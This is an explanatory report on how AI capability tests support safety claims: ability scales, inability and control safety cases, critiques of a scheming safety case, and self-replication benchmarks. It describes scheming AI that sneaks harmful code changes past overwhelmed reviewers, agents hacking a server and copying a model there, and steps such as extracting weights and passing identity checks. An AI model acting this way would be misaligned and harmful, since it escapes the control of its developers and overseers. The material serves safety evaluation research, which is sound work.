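Here d is the demand, a is the model's ability, k is the steepness of the curve and σ converts the result into a probability, as in item response theory. When demand equals ability, the model has a 50% chance of success, so a model with an ability of 4 gets about half the questions at level 4 right.

This separates a model's ability from the difficulty of a particular test. In a preprint with the same title, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) describe a Llama model that got 62% of a set of science questions right. If testers added many copies of the hardest questions, its accuracy would drop below 40%, but its estimated ability would stay at 4.3.

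The same approach can explain why a model does well on one "reasoning" benchmark and badly on another. A small DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 13.3% on the hard section of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems. Its abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were all between 4 and 5. A typical GSM8K problem requires levels 2, 1 and 0 on those scales respectively, while the hard olympiad problems are mostly around 4 and sometimes reach 5.

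ADeLe also differs from methods that discover abilities by looking for patterns in the scores of many models. It fixes its scales in advance and estimates each model's abilities from that model's own results. The ADeLe Team points out that studies using the other methods have found one, two or three underlying abilities, partly because they examined different models and tests. If every model in such a study lacks some ability, the differences between their scores can't reveal it. This matters for dangerous capabilities, because developers want to recognise the first model that has one.

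### How well does ADeLe predict?

The researchers trained a separate predictor for each of 15 models. Each predictor used a question's ratings to estimate the chance that the model would answer correctly. For comparison, they built one predictor from numerical summaries of the words in each question and another by training a language model on the text.

The table gives average AUROC scores. AUROC is the probability that, given one question the model got right and one it got wrong, the predictor gave the first a higher chance of being answered correctly. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

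| New questions | ADeLe ratings | Trained language model | Word summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| From tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| From benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

ADeLe's advantage grew as the questions became less familiar. Its probabilities were also fairly accurate on average, with an error of about 0.04 on the benchmarks left out of training. Predicting from a model's average score alone would give an AUROC of 0.5, because every question would get the same prediction.

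An AUROC of 0.75 still means that the predictor puts one pair in four in the wrong order. The results were worse for some of the stronger models. Zhou and colleagues reported in the preprint that the AUROC for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on unfamiliar benchmarks, whereas GPT-4o's fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. They suspect that the training questions covered too few combinations of demands and that too few were hard enough for the best models.

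### Could it predict dangerous tasks that nobody can run?

In principle, ADeLe is well suited to this problem because testers only have to read a task to rate its demands. They could rate a step in making a weapon, measure the model's abilities on harmless questions and estimate its chance of success without running the model on that step. Zhou and colleagues hope that others will extend the scales to safety, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses ADeLe's ratings in research on measuring propensities.

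The published results don't yet justify relying on such an estimate. The researchers chose written questions with clear right answers and excluded those that needed long responses or had several valid answers. In a cyberattack or a laboratory project, the model or its user has to make many decisions and react to what happens. The scales don't fully cover navigation, and the work didn't include robotics or models that handle images and sound.

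Another weakness is that the most worrying dangerous tasks are likely to be very demanding, but the test has few good questions at level 5 or above. To draw the curves beyond that level, the researchers added an artificial point at level 20, where every model fails, and gave it half the weight. Estimates of very high abilities therefore depend partly on an assumption about questions that no model answered. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since it developed the first version in early 2025.

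Good average accuracy could also hide a serious error on a rare task. A predictor may do well on thousands of exam questions and still give a 1% chance of success to an attack that the model would usually complete. Because the task is dangerous, nobody could run it to discover the error.

Testers could get better evidence by trying the prediction method on harmless projects as long and difficult as the dangerous task. They would publish its predictions before running the projects. If they proved accurate, a prediction about the dangerous task would be more credible, although someone would still have to argue that the harmless projects make similar demands.

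### How much evidence does a claim need?

Salaudeen and colleagues provide a framework for deciding which evidence to look for, based on the principle that claims further from the measurement need more evidence.

They start by asking whether the claim is about a directly measurable criterion or a construct. They then ask whether the test measured that same thing. If it didn't, the result may predict the outcome directly, or the argument may have to go through some underlying ability. The answers determine which kinds of validity need the most attention:

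- Every claim needs content validity, meaning that the test covers the relevant material, and external validity, meaning that the results hold in other settings.
- A claim about a different measurable outcome also needs criterion validity, which is evidence that the test result predicts that outcome.
- A claim about an underlying ability, or one that relies on it, needs construct validity. The evidence includes agreement with related tests and a lack of agreement with unrelated ones.
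- People who use the result should also consider consequential validity, which concerns the effects of interpreting and using the test in this way.

Suppose a developer gives a model 200 harmless laboratory protocols, each with an inserted error, and the model finds 20% of the errors. The developer wants to claim that the model wouldn't significantly help people with basic training to make a known biological weapon. The table applies the framework to that claim and to two weaker claims.

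| Claim | Evidence needed beyond the score | How the claim could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model would find about 20% of inserted errors in similar protocols | Good coverage of laboratory techniques, and similar results with other wording and formats | The test may have left out a technique at which the model is much better |
| The model would give trainees little help when a real experiment fails | A study of several models that compares their test scores with the help they give on harmless experiments | The model may suggest useful checks even though it misses errors in written protocols |
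| The model would not significantly help people with basic training to make a known biological weapon | An account of the abilities the work requires, tests of those abilities, and results from harmless projects of similar difficulty | The model may help with planning, obtaining materials or another stage that the tests missed |

For the claim about trainees, it would be enough to show that the scores reliably predict how much help trainees get. Salaudeen and colleagues accept this kind of practical evidence. They contrast it with the view of the psychologist Denny Borsboom and colleagues, who argued in 2004 that a test is valid only if it measures the attribute it is meant to measure.

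The disagreement matters less for the claim about weapons, because nobody can collect the outcome data needed to test whether the scores are predictive. The developer has to base the argument on underlying abilities instead. Salaudeen and colleagues say this requires a "nomological network", a map of how abilities relate to each other and to observable results, and that AI research lacks an explicit one. The weapons claim, which has the most serious consequences, therefore relies on the least developed kind of support.

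They recommend that decision-makers agree in advance how much risk they will accept, and demand stronger evidence where mistakes could do more harm. A claim about medical triage should require strict conditions and independent replication, while much less evidence can be enough for a claim about puzzle games. By that standard, the developer in the example shouldn't use the 20% score as its main reason for saying the model is safe to release. It could still report how well the model finds inserted errors and use that result alongside evidence about the other stages of making a weapon.

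## What must hold for failed tests to show that a model is not dangerous?

Developers have often justified releasing a model with an inability argument. They report that the model did badly on tasks related to some dangerous activity and conclude that it couldn't do the harm even without safeguards. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) compares this to saying that a robber won't steal a diamond because he is an infant who can't walk. Other arguments that a model is safe are like saying that he is in jail or that he is committed to obeying the law.

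An inability argument can form part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases are already common in nuclear power and aviation. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that the developer must first assume the system is unsafe, then show why its evidence is relevant and sufficient. A developer therefore can't make a safety case just by listing test scores.

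### The steps of an inability argument

Clymer and colleagues set out the standard argument in roughly these steps:

1. A red team, a group that looks for ways to cause harm with the model, lists strategies that malicious users or the model itself could pursue.
2. The team designs proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for the dangerous ones. A model that can't do the proxy tasks shouldn't be able to carry out the strategies.
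3. The model fails the proxy tasks, even after the developer trains it to do them.
4. That training reliably brings out whatever relevant ability the model has.
5. The model will remain unable to do the proxy tasks for as long as it is in use, even if it learns or people modify it.
6. The red team is about as good at finding harmful strategies as the users and AI systems it is trying to anticipate.

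Testers can observe only step 3 directly. The other steps all involve claims about strategies, training methods or later versions of the model that nobody has tested.

The logic of steps 2 to 4 can be written as a chain:

H → P → S

Here H means that the model can carry out the harmful strategy, P that it can do the proxy task, and S that it succeeds in the test. If both arrows hold, a failed test shows that the model cannot carry out the harmful strategy. The first arrow, H → P, requires that the model could not carry out the harmful strategy without being able to do the proxy task. The second, P → S, requires adequate elicitation, so that a model able to do the proxy task would succeed in the test.

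A proxy task that meets the first requirement is hard to find. In one example from Clymer and colleagues, the feared strategy is for a model to copy itself across the internet and earn enough money to keep running. The proxy task is to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online jobs. A model that fails may struggle with this way of earning money, but it might still manage to sell software or run a scam.

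For steps 3 and 4, Clymer and colleagues recommend supervised fine-tuning, in which red-teamers do the proxy tasks themselves and the developer trains the model on their demonstrations. If the model still fails, that is stronger evidence of inability than failure with an ordinary prompt. But the model might have succeeded by a different method from the one demonstrated, and researchers don't yet understand well when this training works.

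Step 5 extends the argument from the tested model to later versions of it. A model that can't help anyone make a biological weapon might work out the missing steps after further training on hundreds of conversations with biology professors. Users may also build better scaffolding, the software that connects a model to tools and guides it through a task. A developer that controls the weights can keep testing the model and withdraw it if necessary.

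Developers can also demonstrate a margin of safety. If a model fails even much easier versions of a dangerous task, modest improvements are unlikely to make it dangerous. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case whose margin allows for a year of expected progress in prompting and scaffolding, plus extra training that uses more than 10% of the computing power of the original training. Once progress has used up this margin, the developer has to prepare a new safety case.

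An inability argument can be very convincing when a model falls far short of dangerous abilities. Clymer and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They consider such arguments practical and potentially strong, but poorly suited to more powerful AI. They argue that a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the abilities the tests are meant to rule out.

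### A template for cyberattacks

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) develop a detailed inability argument for cyberattacks. They begin with the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and divide it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. For most of these divisions, they add a side-claim stating what must be true for the narrower claims to establish the broader one.

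The template first divides attacks into conventional ones, which use known techniques, and novel ones. Nobody can design a test for an attack nobody has thought of, so for novel attacks the template relies on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the model offline. This part of the case is therefore not an inability argument. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm could occur before the developer reacts, and that the developer would have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

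For conventional attacks, the developer draws up risk models that each combine an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, who has some technical training but little knowledge of cybersecurity. This person has up to $1,000 and several weeks to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure, such as the water or energy supply. The claim is that the AI model can't raise the attacker to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, someone with one to three years of professional experience.

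The developer must test at least the easiest risk models, on the theory that an AI model too weak for these won't be capable of anything more serious. That is sensible if the order of difficulty is roughly the same for the model as for people. A model with an unusual mix of abilities could fail an "easy" attack and still help with a harder one.

The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must find a hidden string of text in a system the testers have prepared. One set covers finding flaws and another covers exploiting them. Goemans and colleagues define a proxy task as one on which performance correlates with the wider capability. But their argument requires more than a correlation, because they treat failure on the challenges as showing that the risk model is of no concern.

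Next, the developer sets score thresholds. The best method is to measure how well real non-experts and apprentices do on the challenges using only internet search. The template gives no figures, but suppose non-experts solve 10% and apprentices 35%. If non-experts who use the model solve 15%, it has helped them, but they remain well below the apprentices. Where such experiments are impractical, experts can estimate how each group would do.

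The developer then runs the tests, either with people using the model or with the model working as an agent. Reviewers check the results and the effort that went into elicitation. The table shows where the template goes beyond what the testers observe.

| Stage of the template | What people can observe | What the developer infers |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing attacks into conventional and novel | The attacks that people have reported so far | Monitoring will reveal new kinds of attack in time to prevent serious harm |
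| Choosing risk models | Known attackers, methods and targets | A model that can't help with the easiest attacks can't help with the rest |
| Choosing proxy tasks | How closely the challenges resemble steps in known attacks | A model that fails the challenges wouldn't help an attacker against real infrastructure |
| Setting thresholds | The scores of a sample of non-experts and apprentices | A score below the threshold means little practical help for real attackers |
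| Running the tests | Scores with particular prompts, tools and training | Attackers couldn't get much better results by other means |

Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", reasons why a claim might fail despite the evidence for it. For example, a company under commercial pressure may choose tasks that its model does badly on, so they suggest that outside experts check the choice of tasks. They assume some side-claims without evidence, including that the template has identified all the main reasons why a test might miss a model's abilities.

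The template treats each claim as simply true or false, but a developer will be more confident of some than of others. Goemans and colleagues suggest assigning probabilities to the claims and working out what they imply for the whole case. For example, if an argument depends on five independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The model may well be harmless even if one claim is false, but the failed tests would no longer show that it is.

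### Four assumptions and how they can be false

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) identifies three assumptions behind the inference from failed tests to the conclusion that an existing model is not dangerous: the evaluators have considered every relevant threat, the proxy tasks are valid, and elicitation is adequate. To draw conclusions about its next model, a developer must also be able to forecast capabilities reliably.

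**The tests must cover every threat.** Goemans and colleagues point out that governments may keep some methods of attack secret for national security, so a developer's list of threats could omit a method that a hostile state already uses. The developer can ask its own government's cybersecurity agency for help, but it may still miss threats that no human knows about. In their other paper on evaluations, Barnett and Thiergart imagine a language model, also trained on genomic data, that notices a biological threat specialists have overlooked.

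**Proxy validity.** A proxy task fails if a model could do the harm without the ability the task tests. In a safety case published in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, Google DeepMind argued that a model would need two abilities to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. The first was situational awareness, which includes understanding its own circumstances, and the second was stealth on a par with the most skilled humans. Gemini did poorly on proxy tasks for both.

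*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes cases of severe harm that involved no stealth. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a bad software change at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In both cases, it was enough that a change went through a privileged system and the ordinary checks failed to stop it.

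These were accidents at other companies, so they don't show how likely a model is to cause such damage at Google. But they undermine the general claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. To rely on that claim, Google DeepMind would need to show that its own checks would catch a similar change.

Google DeepMind reasoned by analogy with human employees. Its oversight had been enough to stop all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so an AI under comparable oversight would need comparable skill to succeed. Barrett and colleagues reply that AI systems can work faster and on a larger scale than employees, and may produce more than people can realistically review.

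A model could sabotage a project in a way that no human would try. An employee who wants to slip a harmful change past colleagues has to disguise it well, because they will probably read it. A model that writes thousands of changes a day could disguise its harmful ones badly and still get one through, because nobody has time to read them all. It would fail a test of careful concealment, but that failure would not be evidence that it is safe.

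**Adequate elicitation.** Testers may fail to bring out an ability that an attacker could bring out. For example, a hostile state might train the model further on a private database of software flaws, a possibility that Goemans and colleagues list as a weakness of their template. Developers can gain an advantage over attackers by testing versions of the model without safety training and by keeping the weights secure. Barnett and Thiergart note that this advantage largely disappears once the weights are published or stolen.

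How much elicitation is enough also depends on the threat. If the concern is misuse, testers only need to draw out as much capability as attackers could. If the concern is that the model itself will act against people's wishes, testers have to get close to the limit of its abilities, since it could use skills that no human had managed to draw out.

**Reliable forecasting.** Developers can't test a model before it exists, so they look for precursors, weaker abilities they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. According to Barrett and colleagues, Google applies this reasoning in its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where alert thresholds are meant to give early warning. If a model stays below an alert threshold, Google assumes that any model it develops before the next regular round of testing will stay below the corresponding dangerous level.

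That assumption would be false if a new training method improved the precursor and the dangerous ability at the same time, or if the dangerous ability improved faster than expected. Developers may also be working on the dangerous ability deliberately. Barrett and colleagues point out that situational awareness makes AI products more useful, so a developer has commercial reasons to increase it, even if the developer's safety case relies on the model lacking it.

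### How much support do the failed tests give?

Barnett and Thiergart are more optimistic about testing for misuse than about testing AI systems that act on their own. With enough expertise, evaluators might be able to identify every threat that malicious people could find and choose valid proxy tasks for them. For autonomous AI, they don't see how anyone could currently justify assuming that evaluators can do this. They want regulators to make developers publish and defend their assumptions, and to halt development when the defence is inadequate. Since they think many of the assumptions can't currently be well justified, a regulator who applied this strictly could stop many harmless models along with any dangerous ones.

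A less absolute approach is to ask how strongly the failures suggest that the model lacks the ability. Barrett and colleagues did this for the Google DeepMind case by asking whether the test results would be more likely if the model lacked the ability than if it had it. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't reliably show top human-level stealth on the test tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks such stealth in actual use. Their findings on situational awareness followed the same pattern.

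These judgements come from six reviewers who set out to show that the system wasn't safe and had little contact with Google DeepMind. They chose not to publish numerical estimates because the probabilities would have been too subjective. They praised the safety case for its unusually explicit reasoning, but couldn't tell whether the company had used it to decide on a release or had written it only as research.

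Google DeepMind's theory implies that a model lacking either stealth or situational awareness would be safe, so the safety case's conclusion could still be true if one of its two claims were wrong. However, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which reworks the same safety case, objects that both claims depend on the same method of proxy evaluation, so a single flaw in that method could undermine both.

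### Do companies' reports make the argument?

Google DeepMind's scheming case at least explains how its conclusion is supposed to follow from the tests. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, argues that ordinary evaluation reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually don't. In his view, the companies publish results and state that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, but mostly don't explain why the results imply this.

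His example is OpenAI's o3 and biological weapons. OpenAI reported four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting. On the first, o3 did so well that OpenAI described the test as reaching saturation, where scores are too high to show differences between models. On the other three, OpenAI's models matched or substantially beat human experts. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which meant they hadn't yet crossed its High threshold.

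An inability argument should start from failed tests, but here the model had mostly passed. OpenAI could still have made a case by arguing that novices would get stuck on hands-on laboratory work that written questions don't cover, and supporting this with a trial. It could also have specified a result that would have changed its conclusion. Stein-Perlman found neither an explanation of this kind nor any account of how OpenAI used the scores to estimate how much the model would help a novice.

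He claims only that the published results didn't rule out danger from o3, not that o3 was dangerous. He is less critical of some other reports, writing that Google DeepMind's cybersecurity results were low enough to suggest that its models were safe, though the company didn't disclose its thresholds. OpenAI and the others may have had better reasons that they kept private, but outsiders can't assess those.

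None of the three companies appears to have answered the post directly. OpenAI did respond to a related complaint in February 2026, after it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it had rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking California's AI safety law. According to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the group believes that under OpenAI's own framework, the rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions.

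Part of the dispute was about long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had relied on proxy evaluations and that its internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the judgement. OpenAI has also said it has no definitive way to assess long-range autonomy, so it uses tests that it believes can serve as proxies while it works on better ones. OpenAI is open about this inference, but outsiders still have to trust that the proxies are valid. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode rejected OpenAI's separate defence that the wording of its framework was ambiguous.

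### Inability arguments in 2026

The templates date from 2024, when models failed most tests of dangerous capabilities. Clymer and colleagues wrote that AI systems then seemed "utterly incapable" of causing a catastrophe in any plausible setting. Developers of the strongest models can no longer assume this.

Biology was the first area in which several companies changed their position. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), Stein-Perlman reports that between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all began to say that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. They then based their safety claims on measures such as filters that block harmful answers and security that stops extremists from stealing the weights. In cybersecurity, OpenAI can't make an inability argument for Astra because it found that the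 model meets its Critical threshold.

Developers still use inability arguments for levels of danger they believe a model hasn't reached. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's document, records that the model reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the Critical Capability Level, the point at which Google considers severe harm possible. The second finding is an inability claim, although Google also kept safeguards in place. Google DeepMind (2025) says, in a description of its framework updated in April 2026, that it applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. A mistaken finding of inability would then do less damage, because the model would already have some safeguards.

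Developers sometimes continue to claim that their models are not dangerous after the models stop failing the tests that supported that claim. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic's models had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomy. Anthropic therefore based its assessment of that capability mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

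Many researchers now doubt that failed tests alone can show that a model is not dangerous. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current tests are generally insufficient to rule out a harmful capability. The reworked version of the Google DeepMind case relies mostly on control, meaning measures that would stop the model from causing harm even if it tried. It concludes that many of the objections would defeat a case based on inability alone, and that there is a strong case for removing the inability part altogether.

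Control arguments still depend on failed tests. Clymer and colleagues point out that they have the same structure as inability arguments, except that the developer has to show that neither users nor the model can get around the safeguards. A red team tries to get past the safeguards and fails, and the developer infers that attackers with other methods would fail too. The developer therefore has to justify the same assumptions about threat coverage and elicitation for attacks on its safeguards.

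## What can tests of component skills show about a complete dangerous capability?

Many proxy tasks cover only one part of the activity that worries people. To judge whether an AI system could spread copies of itself across the internet, for instance, testers may check whether it can rent a server or move a very large file to another machine. These are component tasks, which test a single skill or step that the larger activity seems to need. An end-to-end task requires the model to carry out the whole activity.

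Evaluators have good reasons to test component skills separately. Releasing a system to see whether it spreads could cause the harm they are worried about, and would probably involve crimes such as opening an account under a false identity. A realistic imitation of the whole activity is also expensive to build. Component tests can also give earlier warning. If an activity has ten difficult steps, a model that has mastered nine of them may score zero on an end-to-end test, just like a model that has mastered none. Component scores would show the difference, but evaluators would still have to work out what those scores imply about the model's ability to carry out the whole activity.

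### Fault trees

Engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries use fault tree analysis to work out how a disaster could happen. They put the disaster at the top of a diagram and list its possible causes, then the possible causes of each of those, until they reach events simple enough to study one at a time. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute used a modified version of this method to design *RepliBench* (2025), a set of tests related to self-replication. The top of their tree is an AI system copying itself across the internet without human help, and the tests are at the bottom.

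The branches of a fault tree can meet in two ways. At an AND junction, every branch is necessary: to run a copy of itself, an AI needs both its weights and a computer. At an OR junction, any one branch is enough: the AI could buy computing power, steal it or persuade someone to provide it. If the branches are independent and have success rates p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of success at each kind of junction is:

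AND: p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR: 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If a task requires two independent steps that each succeed 50% of the time, the chance of completing it is 25%. The chance rises to 75% if either step is enough, so an evaluator who mistakes alternatives for necessary steps will underestimate the danger.

As with any proxy task, failing a test of a component skill only shows that a model can't carry out a harmful activity if the activity requires that skill. The failure is much weaker evidence if the model could work around the missing skill or a person could do that part for it.

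Now suppose that the model passes the tests of every component. It can carry out the whole activity only if the list of components is complete and the model can also combine them. With L for the ability to link the steps together, the inference is:

C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ … ∧ Cₙ ∧ L → H

Combining component skills into a complete capability involves planning the order of the steps, carrying the results of one step into the next and recovering when something goes wrong. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives an example from biology. Models had learned to search online databases for the DNA sequences for a plasmid, a ring of DNA that genetic engineers use. But they still struggled to design a whole plasmid, for example failing to join the sequences in the right order.

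### What RepliBench tested

*RepliBench* divides self-replication into four domains: obtaining money or computing power, extracting the model's weights from its developer's systems, setting up a copy on another computer, and keeping that copy running for a long time. It tested five leading models on 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families. In one family, the model had to sign up for a cloud computing account, and in another it had to set up a copy of an AI agent that could then set up a further copy.

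The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 counting only the hardest versions of the tasks. The researchers concluded that the models didn't pose a credible threat of self-replication, but could already do many of the component tasks and were improving quickly.

These scores are pass@10, the chance that a model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. Pass@10 is suitable for testing whether a model can do something at all, but it overstates reliability. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 7% of the time has a 52% chance of at least one success in ten. A model with a 7% success rate at every step would almost never complete a long sequence on the first attempt.

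Based on its analysis of the problem, the AI Security Institute says that models that can't do all of the tasks "likely can't autonomously replicate", which could support an inability argument. It doesn't claim that a model that can do all of them could also replicate from start to finish.

How much a failed component test shows depends on whether the complete capability requires that component, and some branches of the fault tree look more necessary than others. Every model failed the know-your-customer task, in which it had to invent a person with matching photographs to pass the kind of identity check that banks use. The researchers expected this to keep models out of the traditional financial system unless a human helped them, which a malicious human might well do. A system also might not need a bank, since the models were good at handling cryptocurrency and had some success in persuading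 simulated people to give them money.

The models' difficulty in setting up copies that would keep running is stronger evidence that they can't replicate, because every way of replicating requires a copy to run somewhere. But a system that made new copies faster than people could remove them might not need any one copy to last.

On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model in early 2023 had a success rate below 5%, but by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. The AI Security Institute reports that the leading models did best at simplified versions of the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but still struggled to set up copies of themselves and keep them running. It judged that the models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

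Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed RepliBench alongside a 2025 study by Pan and colleagues, in which AI systems copied themselves to a machine they could already access. RepliBench covered many separate tasks, while Pan's study covered fewer steps but had the model carry them out together. The reviewers rated RepliBench as weak evidence against a capability for autonomous replication and Pan's study as weak evidence for it. Given this conflict, they called the capability "speculative", and they described the gap between doing the component tasks and replicating under realistic constraints as substantial.

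### How 90% can become 3%

High scores on every component can go with a very low success rate for the whole. Take an activity with 32 steps, all of them necessary and independent, and a model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time. Its chance of completing the activity is:

0.9³² ≈ 0.034

That is about 3%. But suppose the model notices each failure and tries again once, with the same 90% chance of success. It now fails a step only if it fails twice in a row, which happens 1% of the time. Its success rate at each step rises to 99%, and its chance of completing the activity is:

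0.99³² ≈ 0.725

Allowing one retry per step raises the success rate from about 3% to about 72%, even though the model is no more likely to succeed on any single attempt. The table shows how much this gain depends on noticing failed attempts.

| What the model does after a failure | Success at each step | Success at all 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Never retries | 90% | 3% |
| Notices half of its failures and retries once | 94.5% | 16% |
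| Notices every failure and retries once | 99% | 72% |
| Notices every failure and retries up to twice | 99.9% | 97% |

A component test that allows one attempt and records only success or failure can't show which models could recover from a failure. Testers would also need to know whether the model realised it had failed, and whether the real activity would allow another attempt. An attacker can usually try again after a failed login, but may not be able to after a mistake that alerts the defenders.

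An attacker may also be able to repeat the whole activity. With a 3.4% chance of success each time, 20 independent attempts give about a 50% chance that at least one succeeds. A low success rate for the whole activity is reassuring only if attempts take a lot of money, time or effort, or if defenders respond to the early ones.

The same arithmetic limits how much warning component scores can give. If a model succeeds at each step with probability p and can't correct its mistakes, the number of steps N that it can complete with probability s is:

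N = ln(s) / ln(p)

If a model has a 90% chance of completing each step, its chance of completing the whole task falls below one half at 7 steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that with a 99% chance per step, this doesn't happen until the 69th step. A nine-point improvement in the component score therefore makes the model capable of tasks about ten times as long.

Small differences in per-step success matter even more near the top of the scale. A model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time completes the 32-step activity 19% of the time, compared with 72% for a model that succeeds at each step 99% of the time. On a 50-item component test, the two models would differ by about two answers. Evaluators could easily mistake that difference for noise, or decide that the test was saturated and stop using it.

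### When the steps are not independent

In practice, the result of one step usually affects the next. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) derives the formula for N by assuming constant accuracy and no self-correction. It then reports that language models' accuracy changes over long tasks and that they sometimes correct their mistakes.

Several studies found that performance gets worse as a task goes on. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), the average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and agents rarely recovered from an error. The later steps may have been harder. But *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an experiment in which researchers inserted wrong answers into a model's record of its earlier work and the model's later accuracy fell, which suggests that the errors themselves contribute to the decline.

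*Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared the simple formula with the results of ten models. One of them, Qwen3 30B, succeeded at 75.8% of short tasks. The researchers treated long tasks as about four times the length, so the formula predicts a success rate of 0.758⁴, or 33.0%. The model succeeded at 22.2% of long tasks, perhaps because it tended to persist with its mistakes.

The formula can also be too pessimistic. The ten models averaged a 76.3% success rate on short tasks, from which the formula predicts about 34% on long ones, but they actually averaged 50.5%. An evaluator who used the formula to argue that these models couldn't handle long tasks would have been wrong about many of them.

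If success at one step is not independent of success at the others, we can infer very little about the whole activity from the success rates of the separate steps. In the example of 32 steps at 90% each, the model could complete the whole activity in anywhere from 0% to 90% of runs. The rate is 90% if all the failures occur in the same tenth of the runs, and 0% if they are spread out so that every run contains at least one.

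*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls the assumption that errors are independent "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It finds that runs tend to go either well or badly wrong, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict which.

The correct formula for dependent steps uses conditional probabilities, where the vertical bar means "given":

P(all steps) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) × …

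In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) express the risk from scheming as the product of the probability that a model can scheme, the probability that it will if it can, and the probability that it causes an unacceptable outcome if it does. They recommend this for structuring the reasoning, but warn that any actual numbers would very likely be miscalibrated.

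Component tests rarely measure these conditional probabilities. When testers test step 3 separately, they usually prepare a clean starting point with the right files in place. In a real run, the model starts step 3 with whatever it left after steps 1 and 2, which may include errors it hasn't noticed. It may also have used up much of its context, the limited amount of text it can work with at once.

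### A replication test with the steps joined together

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues had AI agents try to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working copy of a model there. They recorded which of eight milestones each run reached, from finding the target to getting an answer from the copy.

The table shows results for three versions of Claude Opus. Each step's success rate is the share of runs that completed it, out of those that completed the previous step, and the average is the simple mean of the eight rates. The researchers left out runs in which the model refused the task. They couldn't give the agents Claude's weights, so the agents copied Qwen, an openly available model, instead.

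| Model and release date | Average success per step | Weakest step | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, May 2025 | 78% | Copying the weights (23%) | 6% |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 86% | Getting the copy to respond (23%) | 16% |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 97% | Getting the copy to respond (85%) | 81% |

Opus 4 succeeded every time at the first four steps and nearly every time at the fifth. Multiplying its last four rates gives the result for the whole task:

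0.97 × 0.23 × 0.50 × 0.50 ≈ 0.06

The calculation works because these rates come from complete runs, so they are conditional on the earlier steps. They are still rough, since only four of the 36 runs reached the last step.

The study also shows both ways component tests can mislead. Some models used two agents, one to break into the server and another to copy the model. With one version of Qwen, the first agent gained full control of the server in 30 of 47 runs, but the second agent started work in only 15. A list of component skills could easily omit this handover. Air and colleagues also found that runs often failed during copying because the agent ran out of context or a file transfer took too long. They didn't regard these failures as limits on the model's capability. Short tests of the separate steps might not have revealed either problem.

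The agents could also skip a step that the researchers expected to be necessary. In a later stage of the experiment, the agents were supposed to log in to a second server and then take full control of it. They completed the login in only 90 of the 114 runs but gained full control in 107, because the flaw in that server gave them a more direct way in. Someone who had tested the login separately and treated it as essential would have underestimated these agents.

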